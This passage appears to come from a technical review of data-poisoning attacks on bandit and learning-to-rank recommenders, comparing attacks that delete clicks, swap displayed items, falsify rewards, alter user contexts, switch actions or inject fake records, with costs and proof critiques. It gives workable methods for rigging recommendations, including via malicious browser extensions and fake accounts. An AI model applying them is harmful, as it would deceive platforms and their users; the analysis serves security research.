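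The experiments do not settle the matter, because neither version of the paper tests the general attack. They compare the tailored attacks with two cruder ones over 100,000 rounds. The first crude attack erases every click on every item except the target. It failed against PBM-UCB even at a linear cost. The second chooses random companions, as the tailored attack does, and erases every click on the other items. It got the target into the list about as often as the tailored attack did, but at a higher cost:

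| Ranker | Data | Saving from the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| PBM-UCB | Simulated, 16 items, lists of 8 | 50% |
| PBM-UCB | MovieLens film ratings, 100 items, lists of 10 | 40% |
| CascadeUCB | Simulated, 16 items, lists of 8 | about 30% |
| CascadeUCB | MovieLens film ratings, 100 items, lists of 10 | more than 50% |

The second crude attack, which Zuo and colleagues present as a trivial baseline, is itself a general attack. It uses no information about the ranker, and in the position-based model it gives the ranker fixed click rates, with every unprotected item at 0. The ranker's regret guarantee therefore applies, as it does when Rangi and colleagues' attacker overwrites rewards with 0. So these savings, a factor of about two, are the closest the paper comes to measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing the ranker.

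Even that factor may depend on the settings. With the UCB bonus above and click rates of 0.6 for the competitor and 0.3 for the target, the crude attack in theory needs fewer deletions. Holding the competitor 0.1 below the target takes about 225 log T plays at 0.4 deletions each, or 90 log T deletions. Erasing every click puts the competitor 0.3 below the target and takes 25 log T plays at 0.6 deletions each, or 15 log T. Zuo and colleagues also report that their tailored attack needed fewer deletions as they raised the margin Δ₀. Once Δ₀ reaches the target's click rate, the tailored attack erases every unprotected click and becomes the crude one. If the crude attack really needs twice as many deletions, the number must therefore rise again at some larger margin, but the paper doesn't show where, or explain why the simulations disagree with the formulas.

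The difference can disappear when a target item is very unpopular, because an attacker who knows the ranker then does the same thing as one who doesn't. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) tested both tailored attacks for 500,000 rounds on ten films, in lists of three, with Δ₀ = 0.1. The attacks changed 2,927 clicks against CascadeUCB and 3,432 against PBM-UCB. The least popular target film had a click rate of 0.082. If the attacks protected the same films as the other attacks in the comparison, the click allowance was zero throughout, and the attacker erased every click on the other seven films. Based on how often the two rankers would show those films, this would take about 2,700 and 3,300 deletions, close to the measured numbers.

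### Swapping the items on the page

Wang and colleagues set a harder goal of making the ranker put the target first in nearly every round. Their general attack changes what the user sees and does not alter the clicks.

The attacker first adds 2K − 1 items of its own to the site, all less attractive than anything already there. It puts the target and the K − 1 most attractive of these items on a protected list, and keeps the other K as substitutes. Whenever the ranker's list includes an unprotected item, the attacker shows the user a substitute in its place. The user reacts to the substitute, but the ranker credits the reaction to the item it had chosen.

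When each list has three places, the attacker uploads five items, numbered from best to worst. Items 1 and 2 are meant to appear with the target. If the ranker chooses a popular film, then the target, then another popular film, the attacker replaces the popular films so that the user sees item 3, the target and item 5. Hardly anyone clicks on items 3 and 5, so the ranker rates the popular films as less attractive than items 1 and 2. It then estimates that the best list is the target followed by items 1 and 2.

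The proof covers every no-regret ranker, which Wang and colleagues define as one that shows the best list, in the right order, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. By the same argument as for the oracle attack, the number of swaps is at most K × R(T) divided by the smallest regret that a list with an unprotected item can add, where R(T) is the ranker's total regret. This attacker only needs to know that its own items are the least attractive and which of them are the better ones, whereas the oracle attacker needs to know click rates.

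CascadeUCB falls outside this definition because in the cascade model every order of the best K items yields the same number of clicks, so the ranker need not put the best one first. Wang and colleagues cover CascadeUCB with a separate theorem, but its constants are large. With 50 items, lists of five and 100,000 rounds, the theorem's guarantee applies only if the target's click rate exceeds those of the attacker's items by about 0.74.

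The attack is also hard to hide, because the ranker ends up showing the target with K − 1 of the least attractive items available, whereas Zuo's random companions are ordinary items from the site. On a page of five recommendations, four would be worse than anything the site offered before the attack, and the site's owner would probably notice the fall in clicks.

### Attack-then-quit

The tailored attack of Wang and colleagues falsifies every click for a short period and then stops permanently. In each round of that period, the attacker reports a click on the target if it is in the list, and no other clicks. This gives at most one click per round, which is possible in either click model.

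The victims are BatchRank and TopRank, two rankers that don't assume a particular click model. *TopRank* (2018), the paper that introduced the second, uses a general click model that includes both the position-based and the cascade model. Once either ranker has enough evidence that one item is better than another, it always places the better item higher and stops comparing the two.

BatchRank begins with all the items in one batch and shows each of them 16 log T times, where T is the number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, that is 184 times. It then calculates a range for each item's click rate and splits the batch wherever the ranges are clearly separate. Under attack, the target gets 184 clicks and every other item gets none. The target's range starts at about 0.90 and the other items' ranges end at about 0.10, so BatchRank puts the target in its own batch and gives that batch first place.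 A batch with one item can't split, so the target stays in first place after the attacker has gone.

Wang and colleagues prove that an attack of length

T₁ = 16 L log T

is enough. For L = 50 and T = 100,000, this is about 9,210 rounds, or 9% of the run. For ten million rounds it would be 12,900, or 0.13%. The formula is cautious, because BatchRank collects clicks on all K items in the list at once. With lists of five, it should finish showing every item 184 times after about 1,840 rounds. The paper bounds the cost by K × T₁, about 46,000 changes. In the cascade model the attacker can't make more than two changes per round, one to erase a real click and one to add a false one, so the limit there is about 18,400.

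TopRank compares items in pairs and ranks one above the other when the difference in their clicks passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues show that the target passes it against every other item at once after at most 4 log(c/δ) appearances, where c is about 3.43 and δ = 1/T. For 100,000 rounds, that is 51 appearances. At first TopRank chooses its lists at random, so the target appears in a fraction K/L of rounds. To be nearly certain of enough appearances, the paper sets

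T₁ = 4 log(c/δ) / ( K/L + (1 − √(1 + 8K/L))/4 ),

and simplifies this to order (L/K) log T.

The simplification is wrong. When K/L is small, the square root is close to 1 + 4K/L − 8(K/L)², so the terms in K/L cancel and the denominator is about 2(K/L)². This makes the formula of order (L/K)² log T. For L = 50 and K = 5 it gives about 3,490 rounds, although the target should make its 51 appearances in about 510 rounds on average. The simplified order is still achievable. A Chernoff bound on the chance that a random count falls below half its mean shows that 8(L/K) log(c/δ) rounds are enough, with the same probability of failure. Here that is about 1,020 rounds, so an attacker who relies on the paper's formula would falsify clicks for more than three times as long as necessary.

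The attacker doesn't need to know which of the two rankers it faces, since at this size the period for BatchRank is long enough for TopRank too. But it must know that the ranker makes lasting decisions. UCB-type rankers don't, because the bonus eventually brings every item back into the list, and honest clicks then correct the estimates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried attack-then-quit on both kinds of UCB ranker and compared it with the tailored attacks of Zuo and colleagues:

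| Ranker | Attack | Clicks changed | Regret after 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeUCB | None | 0 | 2,230 |
| CascadeUCB | Attack-then-quit | 11,265 | 15,100 |
| CascadeUCB | Zuo and colleagues | 2,927 | 146,000 |
| PBM-UCB | None | 0 | 2,510 |
| PBM-UCB | Attack-then-quit | 12,811 | 21,500 |
| PBM-UCB | Zuo and colleagues | 3,432 | 199,000 |

Attack-then-quit used almost four times as many changes and did about a tenth of the damage. Two simpler attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on UCB-type rankers also failed. For 2,000 rounds, one erased all clicks on items other than the target and the other added clicks to the target, but the rankers recovered from both.

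### The two attacks on the same rankers

Unlike Zuo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested their general attack. They ran both it and attack-then-quit against BatchRank and TopRank, with 50 items and lists of five. Both attacks worked, at costs that grew more slowly than the number of rounds. They differed mainly in how soon the target reached first place. Under attack-then-quit, the target was first in nearly every round. Under the general attack in the position-based model, TopRank took almost 500 rounds to identify the target as the best item, and BatchRank took about 60,000, which would be most of a 100,000-round run.

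The delay occurs because the attacker doesn't touch the clicks on the protected list, so the ranker has to learn from unaltered clicks that the target is better than the attacker's own items. Until it does, it shows the five protected items in random order, and the target comes first in one round out of five. This lasts longer the closer the target's click rate is to that of the attacker's best item. Attack-then-quit avoids the delay by giving the target a perfect record.

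The attacker makes no changes in most of those 60,000 rounds. Once BatchRank and TopRank have dropped the unprotected items, the attacker has nothing left to swap, and the measured number of changes stopped rising. For these two rankers, knowing the algorithm reduces the time an attack takes more than the number of changes it needs. An attacker could therefore do without this knowledge unless there is a deadline, as there is for a seller who wants to be at the top of the page for the holidays.

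### What the attacker must know about clicks

An attacker who deletes clicks at random doesn't need to know the ranking algorithm, provided they keep a fixed margin. Like the oracle attack, random deletion only changes which items look best, and any ranker with low regret will learn to place those items at the top.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker still has to know which patterns of clicks are possible, since two clicks in one round would expose the attack on a site where users always stop after the first. But even a possible pattern can work against the attacker by lowering the ranker's estimate of the target's click rate. Suppose a cascade ranker shows the competitor from the earlier example, with a click rate of 0.6, directly above the target, with 0.3. The attacker deletes half of the competitor's clicks, so the ranker records a click on it in 30% of rounds. The ranker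 counts the target as viewed in the other 70%, but users viewed it in only 40% of rounds and clicked it in 12%. The ranker therefore estimates the target's click rate as 0.12/0.70 = 0.17, well below the competitor's 0.30.

The general attack deletes the click, and the proof of Theorem 4 doesn't cover how the ranker interprets the missing click. The tailored attack on CascadeUCB avoids this problem by moving the click down to a protected item. To repair the general attack, the attacker would have to know which click model the ranker uses, which is part of the ranker's algorithm.

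Wang and colleagues cite the same problem as their reason for changing the list instead. In their general attack, real users produce every click, so the clicks fit any click model, including one the attacker doesn't know about. But the attacker must be able to upload items that are worse than everything else on the site and to control what users see. For the latter, Wang and colleagues suggest a malicious browser extension, which could alter the page only for users who had installed it.

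## Personalised recommendations: changing rewards or changing user data

The rankers in the previous section learn one list for everybody. Many sites instead personalise their recommendations using data about each visitor. An attacker can then alter that data as well as fake clicks.

### Learners that look at the user

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each choice, which is a list of numbers describing the user, such as age, location and past purchases. The best arm can differ from user to user, so regret compares the learner with one that always picks the best arm for each user.

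Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, study the linear version. Each arm a has its own hidden list of weights θ(a), and its mean reward for a user with context x is the weighted sum

⟨x, θ(a)⟩ = x₁θ₁(a) + x₂θ₂(a) + …

The learner estimates an arm's weights by regression on the rounds in which it played that arm. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues used on the Yahoo! front page, then gives each arm the score

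⟨x, estimated θ(a)⟩ + bonus(a, x)

and plays the arm with the highest score. The bonus is large if the learner has rarely played that arm for similar users. Linear Thompson sampling, or LinTS, draws a plausible list of weights for each arm and plays the arm whose drawn weights give the highest sum.

### Changing the rewards

Garcelon and colleagues adapt the reward attack that Rangi and colleagues use on ordinary bandits. Their attacker replaces the rewards of non-target arms with random noise that averages 0, rather than with 0 itself. Since all true mean rewards are above 0, the target becomes the best arm for every user, and the attack, like the earlier one, works on any no-regret learner.

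With a single target, the learner recommends something else at most R(T)/m times, where m is the target's mean reward among the users who like it least. If 4% of football fans click on the target article but only 0.5% of other readers do, the bound uses the 0.5% rate.

Garcelon and colleagues describe the cost as logarithmic in their abstract, but their general result, Proposition 1, proves only that it grows more slowly than T. For LinUCB, they derive a bound of order (log T)².

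They also adapt ACE, Liu and Shroff's general attack, and raise the objection discussed earlier, that the altered rewards drift. The drift returns when rewards have no lower limit, because the attacker then has to adapt to the environment. To make up for not knowing how low rewards can go, they offer an attack that works only on LinUCB and uses its confidence widths to decide how much to subtract from the rewards. They say they can prove that its cost is of order log T because they know which learner they are attacking.

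In their experiments, four learners ran for a million rounds on simulated data, on ratings of 40 jokes (the Jester dataset) and on film ratings from MovieLens. On the two real datasets, the learners showed the target in 0.3% to 3% of rounds without an attack. Under attack the shares were:

| Learner | Jester, overwriting | Jester, adapted ACE | MovieLens, overwriting | MovieLens, adapted ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
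| LinUCB | 86.2% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| LinTS | 78.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 99.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 99.96% | 99.98% | 99.93% | 99.98% |
| Exp4 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Adapted ACE did better in all eight of these comparisons, although it has no general guarantee for learners of the usual kind. A likely reason is that its early estimates are so imprecise that the attacker subtracts the maximum allowed, 1, which pushes the altered rewards below 0, whereas overwriting never takes them below 0 on average.

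Exp4, a relative of Exp3, learns which of several advisers to follow. It is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best adviser, so the attack is certain to work only if some adviser nearly always recommends the target. Garcelon and colleagues included such an adviser among their ten. If no adviser ever recommended the target, Exp4 would never show it, whatever the attacker did to the rewards.

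### Disguising every user

An attacker who can change only the context has a harder task, because the reward still comes from the real user. Garcelon and colleagues found such an attack against LinUCB. Suppose the target arm's mean reward is at least ν for every user, and the attacker knows ν. Whenever LinUCB is about to play a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the user's context by 2/ν. LinUCB still chooses the same arm, since this multiplies every arm's score by the same factor. But it then records the user's unchanged reward with the enlarged context, and so underestimates the arm's weights.

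With ν = 0.1, the context becomes 20 times as large. An arm with a true mean of 0.8 then appears to be worth 0.04, well below the target's 0.1.

The attacker has to predict each of the learner's choices, which requires inside knowledge of the learner and is possible only if it doesn't choose at random. For LinUCB, the attack cost is at most of order (log T)³, provided the enlarged contexts stay within the range the learner expects. In simulated data where 30% of the arms were targets, the attack raised LinUCB's share of target plays from 29% to 98.6%, but LinTS's only from 27% to 31%. On the two real datasets, the attack also worked on LinTS, with target shares of 97% and 99%, although no theorem covers LinTS.

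### Disguising one user

The attacker may control only one person's device, for example through malware that edits cookies. The aim is then to make the site show that person the target, with the smallest possible change y to the context x. LinUCB plays the arm with the highest score, so the attacker has to solve this problem:

minimise the length of y, such that for every non-target arm a,

⟨x + y, estimated θ(a)⟩ + bonus(a, x + y) + ξ ≤ ⟨x + y, estimated θ(target)⟩ + bonus(target, x + y).

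Here ξ is a small safety margin. Garcelon and colleagues assume the attacker can read the estimates and bonuses, which are internal to the learner.

This example uses two features, a taste for action and a taste for romance, and leaves out the bonuses and the margin. An action film has weights (1, 0), a romance (0, 1) and the target (0.6, 0.6). For a user with context (1, 0.2), their scores are 1, 0.2 and 0.72, so the site shows the action film. The smallest change to the user's context that gives the target the same score as the action film moves the context to about (0.78, 0.52), a distance of 0.39.

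If the target's weights were (0.5, 0.5), no disguise would work, because its score would always be the average of the other two films' scores, which is never higher than both. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, in general, the problem has a solution exactly when some weights still plausible for the target under LinUCB are not a weighted average of weights plausible for the other arms.

The target's bonus makes the problem non-convex and slow to solve. Leaving the bonus out makes the problem convex and simpler, but the simpler problem can have no solution even when the full problem has one.

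The attacker needs a different calculation for LinTS. Uncertainty about the target helps the attacker in LinUCB by raising the target's score, but in LinTS it makes the target's draws less predictable, so the target needs a larger lead. For a 95% chance of success with ten arms, the method of Garcelon and colleagues requires the target to lead each rival by about 2.5 standard deviations of the difference between their draws.

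The reward attack relies on the learner's regret guarantee, but an attacker who changes user data cannot, because a disguised user still responds according to their real tastes. If a learner kept separate records for each context and the attacker always gave the user the same unique disguise, the learner would still find out what the user likes. The attacker therefore has to exploit how a particular learner generalises from one user to another.

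Garcelon and colleagues tested this on one user chosen at random from 100, with the arm that user liked least as the target. Without an attack, the learners chose this arm for that user at most 0.4% of the time.

| Attack | Simulated | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, full problem | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| LinUCB, simplified problem | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| LinTS, simplified problem | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |
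| Epsilon-greedy, full problem | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |

They attribute the good results on Jester to its geometry. Only 5% of its arms have weights that are averages of other arms' weights, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the simulated data. The difference between 5% and 8% can hardly explain a fall from 98% to 4%, especially as the full problem nearly always had a solution on MovieLens. The missing bonus is a more likely cause.

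The cost grew linearly in every case because the attacker has to disguise the user at each visit. So even the most reliable of these attacks doesn't count as successful by the usual definition.

### Inferring the learner from its choices

An attacker who can't read the learner's estimates might reconstruct them by watching what it chooses. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents such an attack, AdvBandit, on learners that predict rewards with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. The attacker sees the true contexts and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the learner's parameters.

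The attack has four parts.

1. The attacker trains a substitute model to reproduce the learner's last 400 choices, and retrains it every 100 rounds. The model gives each arm an estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
2. In each round, the attacker estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, how much harm it would do and how suspicious it would look. It attacks only in the most promising rounds, normally 4% of them.
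3. It chooses three weights, for effectiveness, for resemblance to normal data and for smooth change over time. This is a bandit problem of its own, in which each combination of weights is an arm, and the attacker solves it with a UCB method for continuous choices.
4. It uses the substitute model to find a small change to the context that best meets the weighted goals.

AdvBandit thus replaces knowledge of the algorithm with a guess that the learner works like UCB. This guess may strengthen the attack. Against R-NeuralUCB, a UCB-type learner with protection against corrupted data, the full attack caused regret of 673, compared with 412 when the substitute only imitated the learner's choices. Random changes to the context, made without a substitute, caused regret of 134. Giving the attacker the true rewards did not increase regret, which was 628, within the margin of error of 673.

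Telikani and Gandomi tried the attack on four neural learners and a linear one for 5,000 rounds. On Yelp restaurant ratings, it succeeded in 79% of attempts against NeuralUCB, 77% against Neural-LinUCB and 66% against NeuralTS, which uses Thompson sampling. The rate was lower against the two learners built to resist corruption, at 58% for RobustBandit and 53% for R-NeuralUCB.

They also varied the number of attacked rounds, with R-NeuralUCB as the victim. The strongest competing attack at every budget was Liu and Lai's, which tampers with the learner's actions.

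| Attacked rounds | Regret, AdvBandit | Regret, best rival | Regret, version of Garcelon and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 59 | 38 |
| 100 | 200 | 126 | 67 |
| 200 | 393 | 231 | 114 |
| 400 | 703 | 461 | 205 |

AdvBandit leads at every budget, but the size of its lead is unclear. For 200 attacked rounds against the same learner on the same data, the paper also reports its regret as 573, 616 and 673, and it puts the advantage over rivals at 2.8 times in one place and 1.3 to 1.9 times in another. Some of this regret also comes from outside the attacked rounds, which can directly add at most 200, because only one of the ten items in each round is worth anything, and it is worth 1.

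The last column also does not show that watching the learner works better than knowing its internals. Garcelon and colleagues' attacker reads LinUCB's estimates and computes the smallest change to the user data that will mislead it. Telikani and Gandomi replaced this with a search that estimates by trial and error which changes help. They tested no attacker that can read the neural learner's parameters, either among the rival attacks or among their variants of AdvBandit, so the value of that knowledge remains unmeasured.

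The theory behind AdvBandit has a more serious problem. According to Theorem 5.2, if the victim is R-NeuralUCB, its regret grows in proportion to the number of attacks, apart from smaller terms. The proof treats an attack as certain to succeed if the target trails the best arm by clearly more than 2Lε, where ε is the largest permitted change to a feature and L limits how fast rewards vary with the context. This condition is backwards. Suppose the gap is 0.5, L is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. The attacker can make the target look at most 0.15 better and the best arm at most 0.15 worse, so a learner with accurate estimates would still rate the target 0.2 below the best arm. The evidence that AdvBandit works therefore comes from its experiments.

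### Targets that no one can promote cheaply

In Garcelon and colleagues' model, each arm has its own weights, so making one arm look worse does not affect the others. In a linear stochastic bandit, all arms share the same hidden weights and differ only in their features. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows that sharing weights can protect the learner.

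Their example has three arms, which could be news articles described by political slant and quality:

| Article | Slant | Quality | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The true weights are 1 for slant and 1 for quality. If the attack succeeds, LinUCB shows article 1 in almost every round, which is too often for the attacker to alter its reward each time. LinUCB therefore learns that article 1 is worth 1, so it gives quality a weight of 1. The attacker can distort only the weight on slant. If LinUCB estimates that weight as s, article 2 appears to be worth 2 + s and article 3 appears to be worth 2 − s. These values add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more and beats the target. For example, setting s to −2 would lower article 2 to 0 but raise article 3 to 4.

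Without article 3, the same value of s would make the target the best article, and the attack would work. In general, the attacker needs a false list of weights that leaves the target's reward unchanged and gives every other arm a lower reward. Wang, Xu and Wang express the search for such weights as a convex optimisation problem and prove that a target is attackable exactly when its largest achievable lead over the other arms is positive. If it is, an attacker who knows the true weights can steer any no-regret learner to the target by generating the other arms' rewards from the false weights, much as in the oracle attack.

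"Attackable" here means that an attacker can steer every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner, LinUCB, is enough to make a target unattackable. In such a problem, whether a low-cost attack is possible depends on the site's algorithm. A site running ordinary UCB on the same three articles would ignore their features, so an attacker could lower the rewards of articles 2 and 3 separately and promote article 1 at a logarithmic cost.

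An attacker who doesn't know the true weights has to estimate the target's reward first. Wang, Xu and Wang's attacker begins by faking all rewards so that the target looks best. The learner then plays the target often, which lets the attacker see its true rewards. After this stage, the attacker tests whether the target is attackable and, if so, switches to the false weights it has calculated.

The best length for the opening stage depends on the learner. Against LinUCB, it is about T^(1/2) rounds, and the total cost is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Robust Phase Elimination, which is designed to tolerate corruption, is more sensitive to a long opening, so the best length is T^(2/5) rounds and the cost is of order T^(4/5). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these formulas give an opening of 1,000 rounds and a cost of about 32,000 against LinUCB, and an opening of about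 250 rounds and a cost of about 63,000 against Robust Phase Elimination.

Using LinUCB's longer opening against Robust Phase Elimination would raise the bound on the attack's cost to order T, which guarantees nothing. Using the shorter opening against LinUCB keeps the bound at T^(4/5). An attacker unsure which of the two algorithms a site runs should therefore choose the shorter opening. Wang, Xu and Wang leave open whether one attack can steer every no-regret learner without knowledge of the true weights.

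### Choosing sets of items

Arms are also linked when the learner chooses combinations, such as a route made up of road segments. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, study learners that see feedback on each part of the combination they choose. An attacker could not practically treat every combination as a separate arm, since 50 items give more than two million sets of five. They therefore require the attack to become efficient after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of items.

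Their attacker makes every part outside the target combination look worthless and leaves the target's parts alone. This works on any learner with a suitable regret guarantee if the target is then better than every other combination. If some other combination is still better, at least one such learner resists every attack that tampers only a little with the rewards. Against CUCB, the standard extension of UCB to combinations, the amount of tampering is of order log T times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

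In the cascade model's ranked lists, the target set never ends up looking worse than another set, but a target route can. Suppose each road segment has a cost between 0 and 1, and the target route includes three segments with an average cost of 0.8, or 2.4 in total. If a two-segment shortcut bypasses them, the attacker can raise the shortcut's apparent cost only to 2, so the learner keeps taking it. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed 100 such targets in a network of 1,892 nodes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The attack cost grew linearly, and the learner hardly ever took the target route. With randomly generated targets, the attack succeeded at a sublinear cost.

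They also prove that some problems can be attacked only by someone who already knows the environment. In their example, the attacker would accept any of n target combinations, but only one can be promoted. With their parameter ε set to 0.1, that one is worth 1.9 and the others 1.7, while a safe alternative, whose reward the attacker can't falsify, is worth 1.8. Even an attacker who knows that the learner is CUCB has to get it to try the targets one after another to find the right one. Each trial requires pushing down estimates that the attacker must later raise again, which takes roughly 1/ε times as many rounds as in the previous trial, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with n.

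An attacker could instead promote one of the n combinations at random, with a 1/n chance of picking the right one. In the cascade model the attacker doesn't need to guess, because any set of items will work, apart from ties, and the attacker doesn't need to know the click rates.

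## Attackers who cannot watch or alter every reward

Most of the attackers in earlier sections see each choice the learner makes and can change the feedback before the learner receives it. With that much access, an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can respond to whatever it does. Attackers with less access have to plan ahead, and a good plan depends on how the learner will react.

### Attacking without seeing the choices

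Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who never learns which arm the learner plays. In each round, before the learner chooses an arm, the attacker sees the reward between 0 and 1 that each arm would give and can change any of these rewards. The attack cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes at least one reward, whether or not the learner plays that arm.

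This attacker can't use the rule of Rangi and colleagues, who overwrite the reward with 0 whenever the learner plays a non-target arm. Without seeing the choice, the attacker would have to overwrite the other arms' rewards in every round, at a cost of T. The attack therefore has to end early, and the attacker has to know how much false data will keep the learner on the target afterwards. It has three phases:

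1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0. All the arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying them all.
2. For C₂ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and the others' to 0.
3. For the rest of the run, the attacker does nothing.

The first phase makes the learner collect many zeros from the best arm. If the attack began with the second phase, the learner would drop the best arm after only a few zeros, and a few unaltered rewards could later outweigh them.

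Xu and colleagues simulated an attack on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with the weaker arm as the target. Against UCB, they set C₁ to 34 and C₂ to 66. Their version of UCB gives an arm with n plays a bonus of √(log T / n). It plays each arm 17 times in the first phase and only the target in the second. The target then has 66 ones in 83 plays, an average of 0.795, which uncorrupted rewards barely change because its true mean is 0.8. The better arm has an average of 0 and a bonus of √(10.8/17) = 0.798, just too little to overtake the target. UCB almost never played the better arm again, although the attacker had corrupted only 100 rounds.

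In general, each rival arm needs about log T/μ² zeros, where μ is the target's mean, so the attacker changes on the order of K log T/μ² rewards. Rangi and colleagues' attacker, who sees every choice, changes about as many. Against UCB, not seeing the choices therefore increases the number of changed rewards by at most a constant factor, as long as the attacker knows the learner is UCB. UCB makes no random choices, so someone who knows its rule and sees all the rewards could work out what it plays.

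Xu and colleagues prove an attack cost of the same order for Thompson sampling on clicks. For epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration probability ε, the cost is of order εT/μ + K, ignoring logarithmic factors. If ε is of order T^(−1/3), a common choice, the cost grows as T^(2/3).

The phase lengths have to suit the learner. In the simulation, both phases lasted 150 rounds against epsilon-greedy. Suppose the attacker had used the UCB settings instead and left the better arm with 17 zeros. Epsilon-greedy keeps returning to that arm at random, and after 136 honest rewards averaging 0.9, the arm's average would reach 0.8, equal to the target arm's. With 75 zeros, this would take 600 honest rewards.

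### Between one algorithm and all of them

Xu and colleagues also have a result for a class of learners they call mean-based, whose choice probabilities depend only on each arm's average reward and number of plays. Raising an arm's average never makes the learner less likely to choose it, and adding plays at the same average never makes the learner more likely to choose an arm that doesn't have the highest average. UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are all mean-based.

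The paper's Theorem 1 gives a weaker guarantee for mean-based no-regret learners as a class than for the three named learners. For any learner in the class, there is some bandit problem in which corrupting a vanishing fraction of rounds causes linear regret. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner settles on the attacker's target, and it gives no phase lengths for a learner the attacker can't identify.

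The result can't extend to every no-regret learner, because Exp3 withstands attacks of this kind. Exp3's guarantee holds for any rewards that an adversary sets before each draw, and a blind attacker does exactly that. Corrupting a round can change the difference between two arms' rewards by at most 2. If the attacker corrupts C rounds, Exp3 therefore plays the target in at most about

(R(T) + 2C) / gap

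rounds, where the gap is the best arm's lead over the target. To steer Exp3 to the target in nearly every round, the attacker would have to corrupt a fixed fraction of the run.

Ma and Zhou's attacker can steer Exp3 at sublinear cost only because it sees each choice and the cost counts only changes to the loss the learner receives. Their template contains false losses in every round, so its cost would be T if counted as Xu and colleagues do. An attacker who sees the choices can use one attack on all no-regret learners, but an attacker who can't see them must at least know that the victim isn't Exp3.

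Knowing the arms' means matters less. In Xu and colleagues' attack, an attacker who doesn't know the means can extend the first phase until it has estimated the target's mean to within a factor of about two, which doesn't change the order of the cost. Their stopping rule counts the target's plays, which this attacker can't see, but counting rounds would also work, because the attacker sees the target's true reward in every round.

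### Redirecting the learner's choice

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who can switch the learner's chosen arm but can't set rewards. For example, if the learner picks arm 1, the attacker can send arm 4 to the environment instead, and the learner credits arm 4's reward to arm 1. The attack cost is the number of switches.

An attacker who knows which arm is worst can use a simple, general attack that substitutes that arm whenever the learner picks anything but the target. Every non-target arm then appears to have the worst arm's mean. The learner still faces fixed reward distributions, so its regret guarantee applies as it does under the oracle attack. Provided the target isn't the worst arm, any learner with logarithmic regret settles on the target, and the attacker replaces on the order of log T choices.

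When the attacker doesn't know the arms' mean rewards, Liu and Lai's attack records which arm truly produced each reward, calculates each arm's average reward minus its confidence width, and passes on the arm with the lowest result. This reverses UCB's rule. The attack doesn't use the learner's algorithm, but their proof that it succeeds covers only UCB. The learner's reward distributions drift while the attacker searches for the worst arm, as they do under ACE, so a guarantee for fixed distributions doesn't apply, and the proof follows UCB's choices directly instead.

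The number of switches needed against UCB is of order log T, but the constants are large. In one simulation, ten arms had means from 0.1 to 1, the target's mean was 0.2 and σ was 0.1. Over ten million rounds, the paper's bound allows about 27,000 switches. An attacker who knew the worst arm would need only about 1,300, because UCB returns to each of the nine other arms about 9σ² log T/0.1² = 145 times. Part of the difference arises because the bound is conservative.

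If the target is the worst arm, switching can't make any other arm look worse than the target. Liu and Lai prove that no attack with a logarithmic cost can then keep UCB's misses below order T^α, for any α below 9/(64K). This limit is weak in practice, since with ten arms and ten million rounds, T^(9/640) is only about 1.25. It also doesn't rule out attacks with larger budgets. An attacker could sometimes substitute the best arm when the learner picks the target, which would make the target look slightly better than it is.

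Liu and Lai have since extended action poisoning to linear contextual bandits, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

### Adding fake records

Someone who wants to promote a restaurant on a review site usually can't change other people's reviews or what the site shows other users, but can post reviews from fake accounts. Zeng and colleagues model this attacker in their paper on fake data injection. The attacker leaves genuine feedback unchanged and adds records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the valid range, which the learner treats as real. The attacker can add a record for any arm at any time, regardless of which arm the learner is playing. The attack has two costs, the number of fake records and the total distance of their rewards from the arms' true means, and both must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

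Against UCB, the attacker lets each rival arm collect a set number of plays, n, and then adds enough records at the lowest possible reward to pull its average down to a chosen level. The number of fake records is

n × (average − level) / (level − lowest reward).

For example, if the rival has 346 plays with an average of 0.8 and the lowest reward is 0, the attacker adds 3 × 346 = 1,038 zeros to lower the average to a chosen level of 0.2. A level of 0.05 would take 15 × 346 = 5,190 zeros. The level is the target's average minus an allowance for noise and a margin of 3σδ₀, where the attacker picks δ₀. With n = log T/δ₀², the margin is wide enough to keep UCB's bonus from causing the rival to be played again before round T. The attacker then needs on the order of log T fake records for each rival.

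The limit on reward size is harder to satisfy than this suggests. The theorem for UCB assumes that the target's mean exceeds the lowest reward by at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, where β(1) is the confidence width after one play. For clicks, with σ = 0.5, ten arms and δ = 0.05, 3β(1) is about 5.4, so no click rate can meet this condition. Zeng and colleagues point out that a weaker condition is enough, and that it only has to hold when the attacker injects the records. By then the target may have been played often enough for β to be small.

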